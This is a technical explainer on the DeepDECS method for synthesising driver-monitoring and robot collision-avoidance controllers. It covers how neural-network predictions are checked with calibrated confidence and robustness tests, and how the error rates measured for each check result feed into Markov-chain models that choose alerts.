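DeepDECS, Calinescu and colleagues' method for designing controllers, tests each prediction with a calibrated confidence check, the GloRo check or both. On an ordinary laptop, the confidence check took 0.2 milliseconds on average. For the driver-monitoring network, the two checks together took 110.2 milliseconds. Calinescu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the United Nations regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

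Surprisingly, the GloRo check accounts for nearly all of this time, even though the test is a single comparison of scores once the Lipschitz bound is known. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds on a graphics card, or 0.04 milliseconds per image. Most of the 110 milliseconds may come from the implementation, such as recalculating the bound for each input.

Activation monitors can also be fast. TRIM analyses the sequence of frames in 0.159 milliseconds on a normal processor and summarises the activations in less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics card. These are typical times on fast computers. To use a monitor in a car, engineers would also need to know its worst-case time on the car's own processor while other software is running.

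### Flickering flags, missing values and too few verified inputs

A driver's readings can hover around the edge of a region. If x₂ stays at 0.6 and x₁ alternates between 0.54 and 0.56, the distance from (0.3, 0.6) alternates between 0.24 and 0.26. The flag switches on and off, although the margin stays between 0.34 and 0.36 and the prediction is never close to changing. GloRo flags can also switch on and off, but small errors cannot flip the accepted predictions, because two inputs that both pass at radius ε and have different classes must be more than 2ε apart.

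One remedy is to raise a flag immediately and clear it only after, say, three passes in a row. Ignoring brief flags would be riskier, because the software would treat an unverified input as verified based on a proof for an earlier one. Some tolerance is reasonable for statistical monitors, which offer no proof anyway. FAME, for instance, uses "consistency windows" to ignore minor fluctuations.

Averaging over time helps less than it would if false alarms were independent. DeepTake's inputs cover ten seconds, so two inputs taken a second apart share nine seconds of data, and their false alarms would tend to occur together. If 5% of inputs caused false alarms independently, three in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 times. In the TRIM experiments, using four frames instead of one reduced false alarms only from 82% to 76%.

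Missing values are more dangerous than flicker because software can easily hide them. Most of DeepTake's rescaled features average zero, so filling a gap with zero inserts a typical reading. All the checks might then pass even though the eye tracker has come loose. It is safer to mark the value as missing and check whether the prediction holds for every value it could have.

In the two-feature network, suppose x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is missing but must lie between 0 and 1. The margin is lowest at the two ends of that range, at 0.2, so the network predicts "attentive" whatever x₂ is. The stored region is not enough to prove this because it covers only x₂ from 0.35 to 0.85. GloRo's test can't be used to prove it either. If the software fills in 0.5 for x₂, the true value could be 0.5 away, so the test would require a margin above 1, but the largest possible margin is 0.5. Engineers would need to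 prepare separate proofs for each sensor that might fail. A failed eye tracker would remove several of DeepTake's features at once, which makes such proofs harder to obtain.

Even with every sensor working, the GloRo check rejects more than half of Calinescu and colleagues' driver inputs. A controller that reacted cautiously to every flag would be cautious most of the time. An engineer can reduce the flags by accepting an input if either the lookup or GloRo provides a proof, since one is enough. For example, (0.6, 0.7) fails the lookup but passes GloRo. The engineer has to track which changes each proof covers, because the two checks may use different distances.

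*Relaxing Local Robustness* proposes another option, certifying that a group of leading classes stays ahead of the rest. Suppose the scores for a driver's reaction are 2.0 for "slow", 1.9 for "medium" and 0.5 for "fast", and each score has a Lipschitz bound of 5. At ε = 0.05, a lead must exceed 0.5 to be certified. "Slow" leads "medium" by 0.1, so the ordinary test fails. But both lead "fast" by at least 1.4, which proves targeted robustness against "fast".

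The engineer can also choose a smaller ε. At ε = 0.035, for example, the needlessly flagged input (0.65, 0.77) would pass. More inputs pass as ε shrinks, but each pass then covers only smaller sensor errors.

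## Lowering the confidence of flagged predictions

A flag shows only that an input failed a check. To choose an alert, the controller also needs the probability that the flagged prediction is wrong. That probability has to come from the network's own class scores or from labelled test data, because a proof about a verified region doesn't cover inputs outside it, where the network may be just as accurate or no better than guessing.

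### Temperature scaling

Ordinary training tends to make softmax scores too extreme. The training labels treat every example as 100% certain, including borderline ones, so the network gains by pushing its scores towards 0 and 1. Calinescu and colleagues correct for this in DeepDECS with temperature scaling, a method that Guo and colleagues introduced. It divides every raw score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

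pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

The driver network in DeepDECS has three classes: attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive. If their raw scores are 2, 1 and −1, the temperature has the following effect:

| T | Attentive | Semi-attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 (plain softmax) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it changes the network's confidence but not its predictions or accuracy. The engineer chooses T on labelled calibration data not used in training, usually by minimising the average of −ln p, where p is the true class's score after softmax. In a two-class network whose winning score always leads by 2, softmax gives every prediction a confidence of 88%. If only 73% of the predictions on the calibration data are right, the best T is 2, which lowers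 the confidence to 73%. In real data the leads vary, so a single T is a compromise.

A common measure of miscalibration groups predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. In the example, this measure falls from 15 percentage points to zero. For the driver network, Calinescu and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 15% for calibration and validation, and 25% for testing.

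### Why calibration fails on unfamiliar readings

With two classes, the calibrated confidence depends only on the margin m and the temperature:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|m|/T)).

In the two-feature network from the earlier sections, an attentive driver at the familiar reading (0.3, 0.6) and a sleeping driver at the absurd reading (−4, 0) both have a margin of 0.5. The network therefore classifies both as "attentive" with the same confidence at every temperature, such as 62% at T = 1 and 56% at T = 2.

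The confidence can become extreme further from the training data. At (10, 0) the margin is 0.5 − 10 − 9 = −18.5, so the network predicts "inattentive" with more than 99.999999% confidence, although no driver has ever produced such a reading. A temperature of about 13 would lower this confidence to 80%, but it would also lower the confidence at (0.3, 0.6) to 51%, which is useless. The engineer would also have no reason to choose such a temperature, because calibration data contain only familiar readings.

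### Counting errors separately for passed and failed inputs

DeepDECS therefore also measures how often the network is wrong when a check fails. The engineer runs every check on a labelled test set, groups the inputs by their results, and counts the predictions in each group:

C_v[k, k′] = number of test inputs with check results v, true class k and predicted class k′.

These counts form a confusion matrix, with true classes as rows and predicted classes as columns. With n checks there are 2ⁿ groups, so two checks on the three-class driver network give four matrices of nine counts each.

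Calinescu and colleagues print the matrices for their collision-predicting robot. This example uses only a statistical check, whether the calibrated confidence reaches 0.8, so passing the check does not amount to a proof.

| True situation | Passed, predicted "collision" | Passed, predicted "no collision" | Failed, predicted "collision" | Failed, predicted "no collision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
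| No collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The network was right for 95.0% of the inputs that passed and 56.3% of those that failed. These figures combine both answers, but the robot receives only one answer for each input, so the relevant error rate is the one for that answer. "No collision" was wrong in 180 of 25,275 cases (0.7%) when the input passed and in 353 of 8,924 cases (4.0%) when it failed. "Collision" was wrong 35% of the time when the input passed and 75% when it failed.

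A failed "no collision" prediction was right 96% of the time, even though the figure of 56.3% makes failed predictions look little better than coin tosses. Some of that accuracy comes from the makeup of the failed group, in which 84% of the robots were not on a collision course. Still, only 4% of the robots in that group with a "no collision" prediction were on a collision course, compared with 16% of the whole group.

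### Two denominators

For their controller model, Calinescu and colleagues need another quantity, the probability that an input of true class k gets the prediction k′ together with the check results v:

p_kk′v = C_v[k, k′] / (number of test inputs of class k).

Of the 5,621 test inputs on a collision course, 2,482 passed and 3,139 failed. The paper's worked example divides by these two subtotals instead of by 5,621, so its four probabilities for this class (0.93, 0.07, 0.89 and 0.11) add up to 2, although the paper's formula requires them to add up to 1. The example also prints 242 where the matrix has 180, which is probably a typing error because 180/2,482 gives the printed answer of 0.07. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same formula, so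 readers should follow the formula rather than the example.

| True situation | Check | Prediction | Share of all inputs in this situation | Share of those with the same check result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | passed | collision | 41.0% | 92.7% |
| Collision course | passed | no collision | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Collision course | failed | collision | 49.6% | 88.8% |
| Collision course | failed | no collision | 6.3% | 11.2% |
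| No collision course | passed | collision | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| No collision course | passed | no collision | 57.9% | 95.2% |
| No collision course | failed | collision | 19.5% | 49.6% |
| No collision course | failed | no collision | 19.8% | 50.4% |

A simulation model that has access to the robot's true situation can use the first column of percentages to sample a prediction and a check result together. The second column is for judging the check. For robots not on a collision course, it gives the gap between 50% and 95% mentioned earlier. For robots on a collision course, a pass raises accuracy only from 89% to 93%, so the check reveals dangerous mistakes much less well than harmless ones.

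Calinescu and colleagues' published software takes the raw counts as input, so the slip in the example may not have affected their controllers. Their description of the data also conflicts with the example by coding a collision course as class 2 instead of class 1. The example's coding must be right, because the paper reports that the network is 91% accurate on a collision course and 78% otherwise, which matches the matrices. The description also implies a test set of 4,000 inputs (20% of 20,000), but the example has 49,000.

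### When the mix of cases changes

The matrices also show a calibration failure unrelated to strange readings. Every prediction that passed had a calibrated confidence of at least 80%, but the "collision" predictions among them were right only 64.5% of the time.

The likely cause is the mix of cases. Calinescu and colleagues collected equal numbers of collision and no-collision examples from their simulator, but only 11.5% of the 49,000 test inputs are on a collision course. If we reweight the counts as if both situations were equally common, the passed "collision" predictions are right 93% of the time and the passed "no collision" predictions 95%. For failed inputs, the figures are 72% and 76%. Both passed figures are now above the threshold of 0.8 and both failed figures are below it, which suggests that the temperature was right for a balanced mix but not for this one.

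Measured error rates depend on the mix too. If π is the share of robots on a collision course, the probability that a "no collision" prediction with check result v is wrong is

π p₁₂ᵥ / (π p₁₂ᵥ + (1 − π) p₂₂ᵥ),

where class 1 is a collision course and class 2 is none. The test set has π = 0.115, which gives the 0.7% and 4.0% above. In their model of the robot's journey, Calinescu and colleagues assume π = 0.25 whenever another moving agent is nearby. At that share, the error rates rise to 1.8% after a pass and 9.6% after a failure.

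The engineer has to make the same correction for a driver-monitoring network. A simulator study in which drivers read and text on instruction probably contains far more inattention than an ordinary commute. Copying error rates from the simulator would then make "attentive" predictions look less reliable than they are on the road, and "inattentive" predictions more reliable. The correction assumes that drivers in each class look the same to the sensors in both settings. Whether they do is a separate question about the test data.

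### The driver network

On the driver network, well over half of the test inputs passed the confidence check, and slightly under half passed the GloRo robustness check. Well over half passed at least one of the two. Predictions that passed were much more likely to be right than those that failed. Calinescu and colleagues put the driver data and the network online, so other researchers can recompute all four matrices and try other thresholds.

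The confidence check turned out to be more useful for controlling the driver alerts than the robustness check, and adding the second to the first made almost no difference. This makes sense because both checks depend on how far the winning class leads. In a two-class network, a calibrated confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of

T × ln 4 ≈ 1.39T,

and GloRo's tighter version requires a lead above Kε, where K is the Lipschitz bound. Both are thresholds on the same number, so every input that passes the stricter check also passes the other. One of the four groups is then always empty. With three classes the overlap is no longer exact, but a large lead still helps an input pass both.

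A lookup of verified regions depends on where the input lies instead of on the lead, so it could add information. DeepDECS accepts any check that is fast enough to run while driving, and the engineer can build the matrices for a region lookup in the same way. The matrices would show whether driver predictions are right more often inside verified regions, which no proof can establish.

Calinescu and colleagues also prove that adding a check never makes the best achievable controller worse. Even a check that passed every wrong prediction and failed every right one would be useful, because the pattern would appear in the matrices and the controller could reverse the check's results. A random check would have no effect. The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the probabilities exactly. In practice, each new check divides the same test data into twice as many groups, so the estimates become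 less certain.

### Rejecting, capping or replacing the confidence

The simplest response to a flag is to reject the prediction. Calinescu and colleagues cite a similar driving system by Michelmore and colleagues that switches to fail-safe actions when the network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Rejection doesn't require an estimate of the error rate, but it would discard 41% of the robot's predictions, including 8,571 correct predictions of "no collision".

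A cap keeps the prediction but limits its confidence. If the limit is u and the winning class c has a score above u, the software lowers that score to u and increases the others in proportion:

p′_c = u,
p′_j = p_j × (1 − u) / (1 − p_c) for every other class j.

With u = 0.5, the scores of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 become 0.5, 0.440 and 0.060. If u were 0.4, they would become 0.4, 0.528 and 0.072, and the predicted class would switch from "attentive" to "semi-attentive". An engineer who wants to avoid such switches can mix the scores with equal probabilities instead:

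p′_j = λp_j + (1 − λ)/K, with λ between 0 and 1.

For λ = 0.5 this gives 0.519, 0.296 and 0.184. The winning class has about the same confidence as under the cap of 0.5, but "inattentive" gets 18% instead of 6%. That difference could easily determine whether the car sounds an alert, and neither figure comes from data.

Lowering confidence can also reduce safety, because doing so for an "inattentive" prediction could cancel an alert that the driver needs. Doing so for an "attentive" prediction results in more precautions. It is therefore safer to cap confidence only for predictions that would reduce the number of alerts.

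Replacing the network's score with the measured error rate avoids arbitrary numbers. For a flagged "no collision", the robot would use a 4.0% probability of a collision course, or 9.6% if it expects the higher share of collision courses. In the three-class driver network, a column of the confusion matrix for flagged inputs gives a probability for each true class. Using measured rates also accounts for the asymmetry between the two collision predictions. A flagged "collision" was right only 25% of the time, but that is more than twice the share of collision courses in the test set, so the robot has reason to take it seriously.

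The drawback is that every flagged input with the same predicted class gets the same probability, whether it narrowly missed the check or resembles nothing in the training data. The engineer can divide the data further. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates a separate probability for each environment condition from recorded sensor data. For driver monitoring, day and night would be an obvious division. Measured rates are better than a cap where there are enough labelled examples. No relevant rate can be measured for readings unlike any in the test set, so rejecting them is the only clearly justified rule.

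### Sets of classes

Conformal prediction replaces the single class with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Take n labelled calibration inputs that played no part in training.
2. For each input, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the network's score for the true class. A high s means that the network gave the truth a low score.
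3. Sort these values and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, output every class whose score is at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, q is the 18th smallest value. If q is 0.75, the set contains every class with a score of at least 0.25. For scores of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the software would output "attentive or semi-attentive".

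The prediction set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α, however poorly calibrated the scores are. Bad scores only make the sets larger. The guarantee requires the new input and the calibration inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Readings taken a second apart from one driver violate this condition, as do readings from a kind of driver missing from the calibration data.

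An engineer can calculate a separate q for flagged inputs, so that the guarantee holds for that group on its own. If q were 0.97 for flagged inputs, the set would include every class with a score of at least 0.03, which in this example is all three. The controller would then get no information about the driver, just as if the software had rejected the prediction. For other flagged inputs, the set might still exclude "inattentive", which is useful information that would be lost if the software rejected the prediction.

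The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for a rare class. For example, a cruder rule for the robot outputs only "no collision" when that prediction passes the check, and both classes otherwise. The set contains the true class for 99.6% of the test inputs, and it contains a single class for 52% of them. But all 180 errors occur on inputs where the robot is on a collision course, and the set contains the true class for only 96.8% of such inputs. If inattentive drivers are rare, a 98% guarantee could hold even if the set missed nearly all of them. Calculating a separate q for each true class solves this, provided there are enough recorded examples of inattention.

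### Proving properties of the confidence itself

Local robustness concerns only the predicted class. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the confidence. In one example, a network correctly classifies a photograph of a ship with 96% confidence. After small changes to the pixels, it still answers "ship", but with only 22% confidence. In another, the network recognises a horse with 86% confidence, and small changes turn the answer into "deer" at 24%. Under ordinary local robustness, the ship counts as a success and the horse as a failure.

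The paper defines three alternatives for all inputs within ε of the original:

- Relaxed robustness allows the class to change if the confidence in the new class is below a threshold τ.
- Strong robustness applies to an original prediction with high confidence and requires the class to stay the same with a confidence above a second, lower threshold.
- Smoothness requires the confidence in the original class to change by less than a fixed amount.

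Relaxed robustness fits well with a run-time confidence check. If an engineer proves this property for τ = 0.8 and the car flags every prediction with confidence below 0.8, a sensor error of up to ε cannot change the class without also causing a flag.

In the two-feature network, the prediction at (0.3, 0.6) is "attentive" with 62% confidence. The lowest margin within radius ε is 0.6 − 2ε, so the class is stable for every ε below 0.3. A confidence of 55% needs a margin of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2, so "attentive" keeps at least that confidence only for ε up to about 0.2. If the engineer allows the class to change as long as the confidence in "inattentive" stays below 60%, the radius grows to about 0.5.

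Softmax contains exponentials, which many verifiers cannot handle exactly. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace each condition on the confidence with a condition on the lead of the winning raw score. For K classes and a threshold b between 0 and 1,

confidence > b if the lead is above ln((K − 1)b / (1 − b)),
confidence < b if the lead is below ln(b / (1 − b)).

For three classes and b = 0.8, the two limits are ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Between them, whether the confidence reaches b depends on the third class's score. Raw scores of 1.7, 0 and −5 give a confidence of 84%, while 1.7, 0 and 0 give 73%. With two classes, the limits are equal, so the replacement is exact.

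Proofs that use these limits are valid, but a counterexample may not be real. With a threshold of 80%, the method guarantees only that a counterexample to relaxed robustness has a confidence of at least 31% for a network with ten classes, or 67% for one with three. An engineer can check whether a counterexample is real by calculating its exact softmax score. The limits also assume plain softmax, so if the car uses calibrated scores, the engineer must multiply both limits by T.

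Many verifiers also expect simple conditions on the output, and these properties combine several. Afzal and colleagues append extra layers to the network that merge the conditions into one number. To test whether the first of three classes leads both others by at least δ, for example, the additional output can be

y = ReLU(z₂ + δ − z₁) + ReLU(z₃ + δ − z₁),

which is zero exactly when both conditions hold. Any standard verifier can then analyse the extended network. They tried the method on 8,870 queries for image classifiers, the largest with 138 million learned numbers. On handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN with the additional layers did better than Marabou, and Marabou itself did better with the layers than with the conditions written out directly. On many of the larger networks Marabou ran out of memory.

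All of these proofs concern the network's score, so a network can be provably confident and wrong throughout a region. For flagged inputs, an engineer would instead want the confidence to stay low wherever there are no training data. The method can express an upper limit on the confidence, but networks built from ReLUs often violate it, as the reading at (10, 0) shows for "inattentive". However, the two-feature network's margin for "attentive" never exceeds 0.5, so its confidence that a driver is attentive can't exceed 62%, which is the confidence it assigns to the sleeping driver at (−4, 0).

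## Choosing driver alerts from discounted predictions

Suppose the network predicts that the driver is attentive, and the controller has to decide whether to issue an alert anyway. Let p be the probability that the driver is actually inattentive, M the cost of missing an inattentive driver and F the cost of a needless alert. On average, staying silent costs pM and alerting costs (1 − p)F. The controller should therefore alert when

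p > F / (F + M).

If failing to alert an inattentive driver is 50 times as bad as a needless alert, the system should alert when the probability of inattention exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. For Calinescu and colleagues' collision-predicting robot, "no collision" predictions were wrong 0.7% of the time when they passed the confidence check and 4.0% of the time when they failed it. If the same rates applied to "attentive" predictions, such a prediction would lead to an alert only if it failed the check.

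The decision depends more on how common inattention is than on the exact cost ratio. With these error rates, any ratio between 24 and about 140 leads to the same two actions. But when the robot was on a collision course a quarter of the time, the error rate after a pass rose to 1.8%, just below the threshold.

TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* (2025), written for the British Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, describes fatigue and distraction as highly associated with a higher risk of collision. This association supports setting M well above F, but it isn't enough to determine whether the ratio should be 20 or 200.

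The formula also assumes that every alert works. If an alert restores attention only with probability q, it prevents only that share of the cost of a miss, and the threshold becomes

p > F / (F + qM).

For q = 0.5 and the same cost ratio, the threshold is 1/26, or 3.8%, so a probability of 4.0% barely justifies an alert. The value of an alert also depends on what would happen without it. A driver who glances at a phone may look up within seconds, while one absorbed in a film may not look up for half an hour. A single-decision formula can represent these differences only through M, so it makes sense to model the whole trip.

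### From one decision to a whole trip

DeepDECS uses a Markov chain, a model that moves between a fixed set of states with known probabilities that depend only on the current state. In each cycle, the car switches alerts on or off, the driver's state changes, and the controller picks the next alerts.

The engineer first writes this model as if the car always knew the driver's true state. DeepDECS then adds the network's prediction and the check results. Write P(k → k′) for the probability that the driver moves from state k to state k′, and p_k′jv for the share of test inputs of class k′ that get prediction j and check result v. The probability that all of this happens in one step is

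P(k → k′) × p_k′jv.

The model tracks k′ because risk depends on the driver's true state, but the controller can use only j and v. The alert for each combination of prediction and check result is an unknown. PRISM, a model-checking program, calculates the expected risk and nuisance of a trip for any set of alert choices, and a search program looks for the best sets.

The method is easier to follow with two driver states, one kind of alert and invented numbers. Every four seconds, an attentive driver becomes inattentive with a probability of 2%. An inattentive driver becomes attentive again with a probability of 10% without an alert and 60% with one. The network and its check behave as follows:

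| Driver | "Attentive", passed | "Attentive", failed | "Inattentive", passed | "Inattentive", failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 70% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Inattentive | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% |

Let b be the probability that an inattentive driver gets an alert, and s the long-run share of time that the driver is inattentive. In the long run, drivers lose attention as often as they regain it:

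0.02(1 − s) = (0.1 + 0.5b)s, so s = 0.02 / (0.12 + 0.5b).

A 45-minute trip contains 675 four-second steps. If each step with an inattentive driver adds 4 to the risk, the total risk is 675 × 4 × s. There are four combinations of prediction and check result, and the controller can alert or stay silent for each, which makes 16 possible controllers. These five are the ones worth considering:

| The controller alerts on | b | Risk per trip | Needless alerts per trip |
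|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| "inattentive" if passed | 0.5 | 146 | 32 |
| every "inattentive" | 0.8 | 104 | 97 |
| every "inattentive", and "attentive" if failed | 0.95 | 91 | 196 |
| everything | 1 | 87 | 653 |

Each of the five is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other controller reduces either risk or needless alerts without increasing the other. Together they form a Pareto front. Each of the other 11 controllers, such as one that alerts only on failed "inattentive" predictions, is worse than one of these five in both respects.

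Suppose the risk must not exceed 100. Without the check, the controller can't treat passed and failed predictions differently, so it has to alert all the time to meet the limit, which produces 653 needless alerts. With the check, it can meet the limit with 196 needless alerts.

This comparison somewhat overstates the check's benefit, because a controller could also decide at random whether to alert. Without the check, alerting on every "inattentive" prediction and a random fifth of the "attentive" ones brings the risk to exactly 100, with about 208 needless alerts. A controller that uses the check and alerts at random on 27% of the failed "attentive" predictions reaches the same risk with about 124 needless alerts. DeepDECS allows random choices, and Calinescu and colleagues used them for the robot, but their driver controller always responds the same way to the same prediction and check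 results.

They also prove that a controller with perfect knowledge of the driver's state can achieve anything that a controller with a neural network can. Engineers can therefore easily check whether perfect knowledge would meet their requirements before they try to improve the network. In the example, perfect knowledge would eliminate the needless alerts, but the risk would still be 87 because drivers don't always respond. If the limit were 80, a better network could not meet it, and the engineer would have to find more effective alerts.

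### The Safe-SCAD model

The driver model of Calinescu and colleagues has three driver states (attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive) and three kinds of alert (visual, acoustic and haptic, such as a vibrating seat). Each kind can be on or off, which gives eight combinations that the controller stores as numbers from 0 to 7. For example, 5 (101 in binary) means the visual and haptic alerts are on and the acoustic one is off.

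The system checks the driver every four seconds. The probability that the driver becomes more or less attentive depends on the current state and on which alerts are on. The researchers calculated these probabilities from historical data.

The risk weight is 0 for an attentive driver, 1 for a semi-attentive one and 4 for an inattentive one. The nuisance score depends on the alerts. Over a 45-minute trip, expected total risk must be at most 100 and expected total nuisance at most 6,000. The search's objectives are to minimize both totals within these limits.

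If the model adds the risk weight once per check, a driver could be inattentive for 25 of the 675 checks, or 100 seconds in total, before reaching the limit. A driver who was never fully inattentive could be semi-attentive for 100 checks, or nearly seven minutes. The nuisance limit averages about nine points per check. Neither score has a natural unit, so a risk of 100 does not translate into a crash rate, and another team could reasonably choose weights of 0, 1 and 10.

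Both limits apply to averages over many trips. A controller with an expected risk of 90 meets the limit even if some trips reach 200. An engineer who cares about the worst trips could instead limit the probability that risk exceeds some value.

Without a check, the controller needs one alert combination for each of the three predictions, so there are 8³ = 512 possible controllers. One check doubles the number of cases to six, which gives 8⁶ = 262,144 controllers. Two checks give twelve cases and 8¹², or about 69 billion, controllers. Calinescu and colleagues therefore searched with EvoChecker, a program that uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and stops after at most 200,000 evaluations. The search took five hours on five processors.

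A genetic algorithm may miss the best controllers. For one check, though, an exhaustive search could confirm the results, because trying every controller would take only about 30% more evaluations than the algorithm was allowed. The search happens before deployment. In the car, the checks take at most about a tenth of a second, and the controller then only has to look up the right alert combination in a short table.

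### What the checks contributed

As a baseline, Calinescu and colleagues designed driver-alert controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. They report that "none of the points on the expected Pareto front meets the two constraints", which refers to the performance predicted by the design calculations. They describe the controllers' actual performance as considerably different, but this doesn't mean that every controller would also break the constraints in use.

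It may seem odd that assuming a perfect network produces predictions that are too pessimistic, but this is what happened for the robot. Its network was right 91% of the time on a collision course and 78% of the time otherwise. If the robot is really on a collision course in 25% of cases, the network predicts a collision in

0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 39%

of them. A design that takes those predictions as the truth would assume far more danger than there is. Only two of the baseline controllers for the robot appeared to meet its safety limit.

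The remaining controllers all take the network's errors into account. Even the version without a check uses the network's overall error rates. To compare them, Calinescu and colleagues designed a further set of controllers for a car that always knows the driver's true state. They then measured how close each Pareto front comes to this ideal one. One measure is the average distance from a point on the ideal front to the nearest point on the front being tested, where lower is better. The other is the area that a front covers relative to a fixed reference point, where higher is better. The earlier version of the paper gives these values for the driver:

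| Checks used | Average distance | Area (in units of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300.16 | 8.31 |
| Robustness | 77.85 | 8.52 |
| Confidence | 48.35 | 8.93 |
| Both | 40.78 | 8.94 |

The calibrated confidence check clearly did better than the robustness check, but how much better depends on the measure. The confidence check reduced the distance by 84% and the robustness check by 74%, but by area, the gain from the confidence check was about three times as large. Using both checks was only marginally better than using the confidence check alone, and in the journal article Calinescu and colleagues describe the two fronts as almost indistinguishable by eye.

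The distances reflect nuisance more than safety. Risk on the published plot runs from 0 to 100, while nuisance runs from 0 to 6,000. A distance of 300 must therefore come mostly from nuisance, where it is 5% of the limit. Dividing each score by its limit before calculating the distance would give the two equal weight.

In the driver data, every prediction that passed the robustness check also passed the confidence check, so adding the robustness check could only divide the confident predictions into robust and less robust ones. It could not clear any prediction the confidence check had flagged, and it gave no new warning about the predictions most likely to be wrong.

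For the robot, the robustness check did slightly better than the confidence check, with distances of 0.13 and 0.14 respectively, compared with 0.20 for no check. Engineers therefore can't assume that the best check for one network will be best for another. The driver result still somewhat weakens the case for using proofs to guide alerts, since a simple statistical threshold produced most of the improvement, but the experiment did not include a lookup of verified regions.

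### Why another check can't hurt, and when it can

Calinescu and colleagues have a simple proof that an additional check never makes the best achievable controller worse. Take any controller designed without the new check and give it the same response whether the new check passes or fails:

response(j, v, pass) = response(j, v, fail) = response(j, v).

The probabilities of the two new groups add up to the probability of the old group, so the expected risk and nuisance stay the same. The new set of possible controllers therefore includes a copy of every old one, so the best controller in the new set must be at least as good as the best in the old set.

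However, a useless check can look useful by chance when the probabilities are estimated from test data. Suppose "attentive" predictions are wrong 1.5% of the time and the alert threshold is 1/51 (about 1.96%), so the system should not alert the driver. With 1,000 test predictions, the measured error rate would still exceed the threshold about 12% of the time.

Suppose an added check fails 100 of the 1,000 predictions at random. The true error rate in that group is still 1.5%, but two or more errors, which occur about 44% of the time, push the measured rate above the threshold. The controller would then alert on a tenth of all "attentive" predictions for no reason, and its calculated performance would be better than its real performance.

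One remedy is to choose the controllers on one set of drivers and measure their risk and nuisance on a different set. A second is to add a check only if it improves the results by more than chance would explain. A difference as small as that between 8.93 and 8.94 would be a poor reason to add a check. Each new check also multiplies the number of possible controllers, so a genetic algorithm with a fixed number of evaluations may find worse controllers than before, even though better ones exist.

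Errors can persist from one step to the next, but the Markov chain draws a new prediction every four seconds as if each had an independent chance of detecting an inattentive driver. Consecutive predictions share data because DeepTake's inputs cover ten seconds. If a driver daydreams with both eyes on the road, the network may also repeat its error until the daydream ends.

In the two-state example, the fourth controller misses an inattentive driver 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, a period of inattention lasts 1.74 steps on average. Suppose instead that the controller alerts throughout 95% of these periods and misses the other 5% completely. A missed period lasts ten steps on average because the driver has to recover unaided, and the overall average rises to

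0.95 / 0.6 + 0.05 / 0.1 ≈ 2.08 steps.

The risk per trip rises from 91 to 108, which exceeds the limit of 100, although the network's error rates are the same. The engineer can fix this by adding a state for "inattentive and hard to detect", but estimating its probabilities requires recordings of long periods of inattention, because a confusion matrix gives only mean error rates.

Calinescu and colleagues tested their robot controllers by simulating 100 journeys at each of three lengths (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The simulated travel times and collision rates got closer to the calculated ones as the journeys got longer. This supports the robot model, but it doesn't show how strongly a driver's errors are linked over time.

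A single set of error rates for the whole trip can also hide conditions in which the network makes more errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds a separate Markov chain for each environment condition and includes an error state that the system should not reach. Retraining the network also changes its error rates, so the controller has to be redesigned. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* automates this redesign for a robot by feeding the updated network's error rates into PRISM.

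### Alert fatigue

A low threshold produces mostly needless alerts. If the controller alerts whenever there is a 4% chance that the driver is inattentive, 24 out of 25 of those alerts go to a driver who is paying attention. If one check in ten leads to such an alert, the driver hears about 67 of them in 45 minutes, and about 65 are needless. Every alert is correct according to the cost formula, but few drivers would put up with this for long.

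Drivers who get needless alerts may respond more slowly to later ones, ignore them or switch the system off. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It makes F hard to estimate, because the harm from a needless alert includes both the annoyance at that moment and the reduced effectiveness of the next alert.

The Safe-SCAD model can't represent this effect because the driver's modeled response depends on which alerts are on, but not on how many needless ones came before. The nuisance score limits the number of alerts but doesn't affect whether the driver responds to them.

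In the two-state example, about 82% of the alerts are needless if the controller alerts on every "inattentive" prediction. Also alerting on the failed "attentive" predictions raises this to 90%. The calculated risk then falls from 104 to 91, but only if drivers keep responding 60% of the time. If the additional alerts reduce the response rate to 40%, the risk rises to 133, which is higher than without them.

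An engineer could add a level of alert fatigue to the driver's state. It would rise with each alert and fall during periods without alerts, and the driver's response would depend on it. Three levels would triple the number of states in the driver model, which a model checker could handle. The probabilities would be hard to estimate because a single simulator session is too short to show how someone responds after months of false alarms. The data would have to come from people who use the system every day.

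The system could respond to a flagged "attentive" prediction with a milder alert, such as a small light, and reserve the buzzer and vibrating seat for predictions of inattention that passed the check. The eight alert combinations allow this, but it helps only if an inattentive driver notices the light.

### Other responses to a flagged prediction

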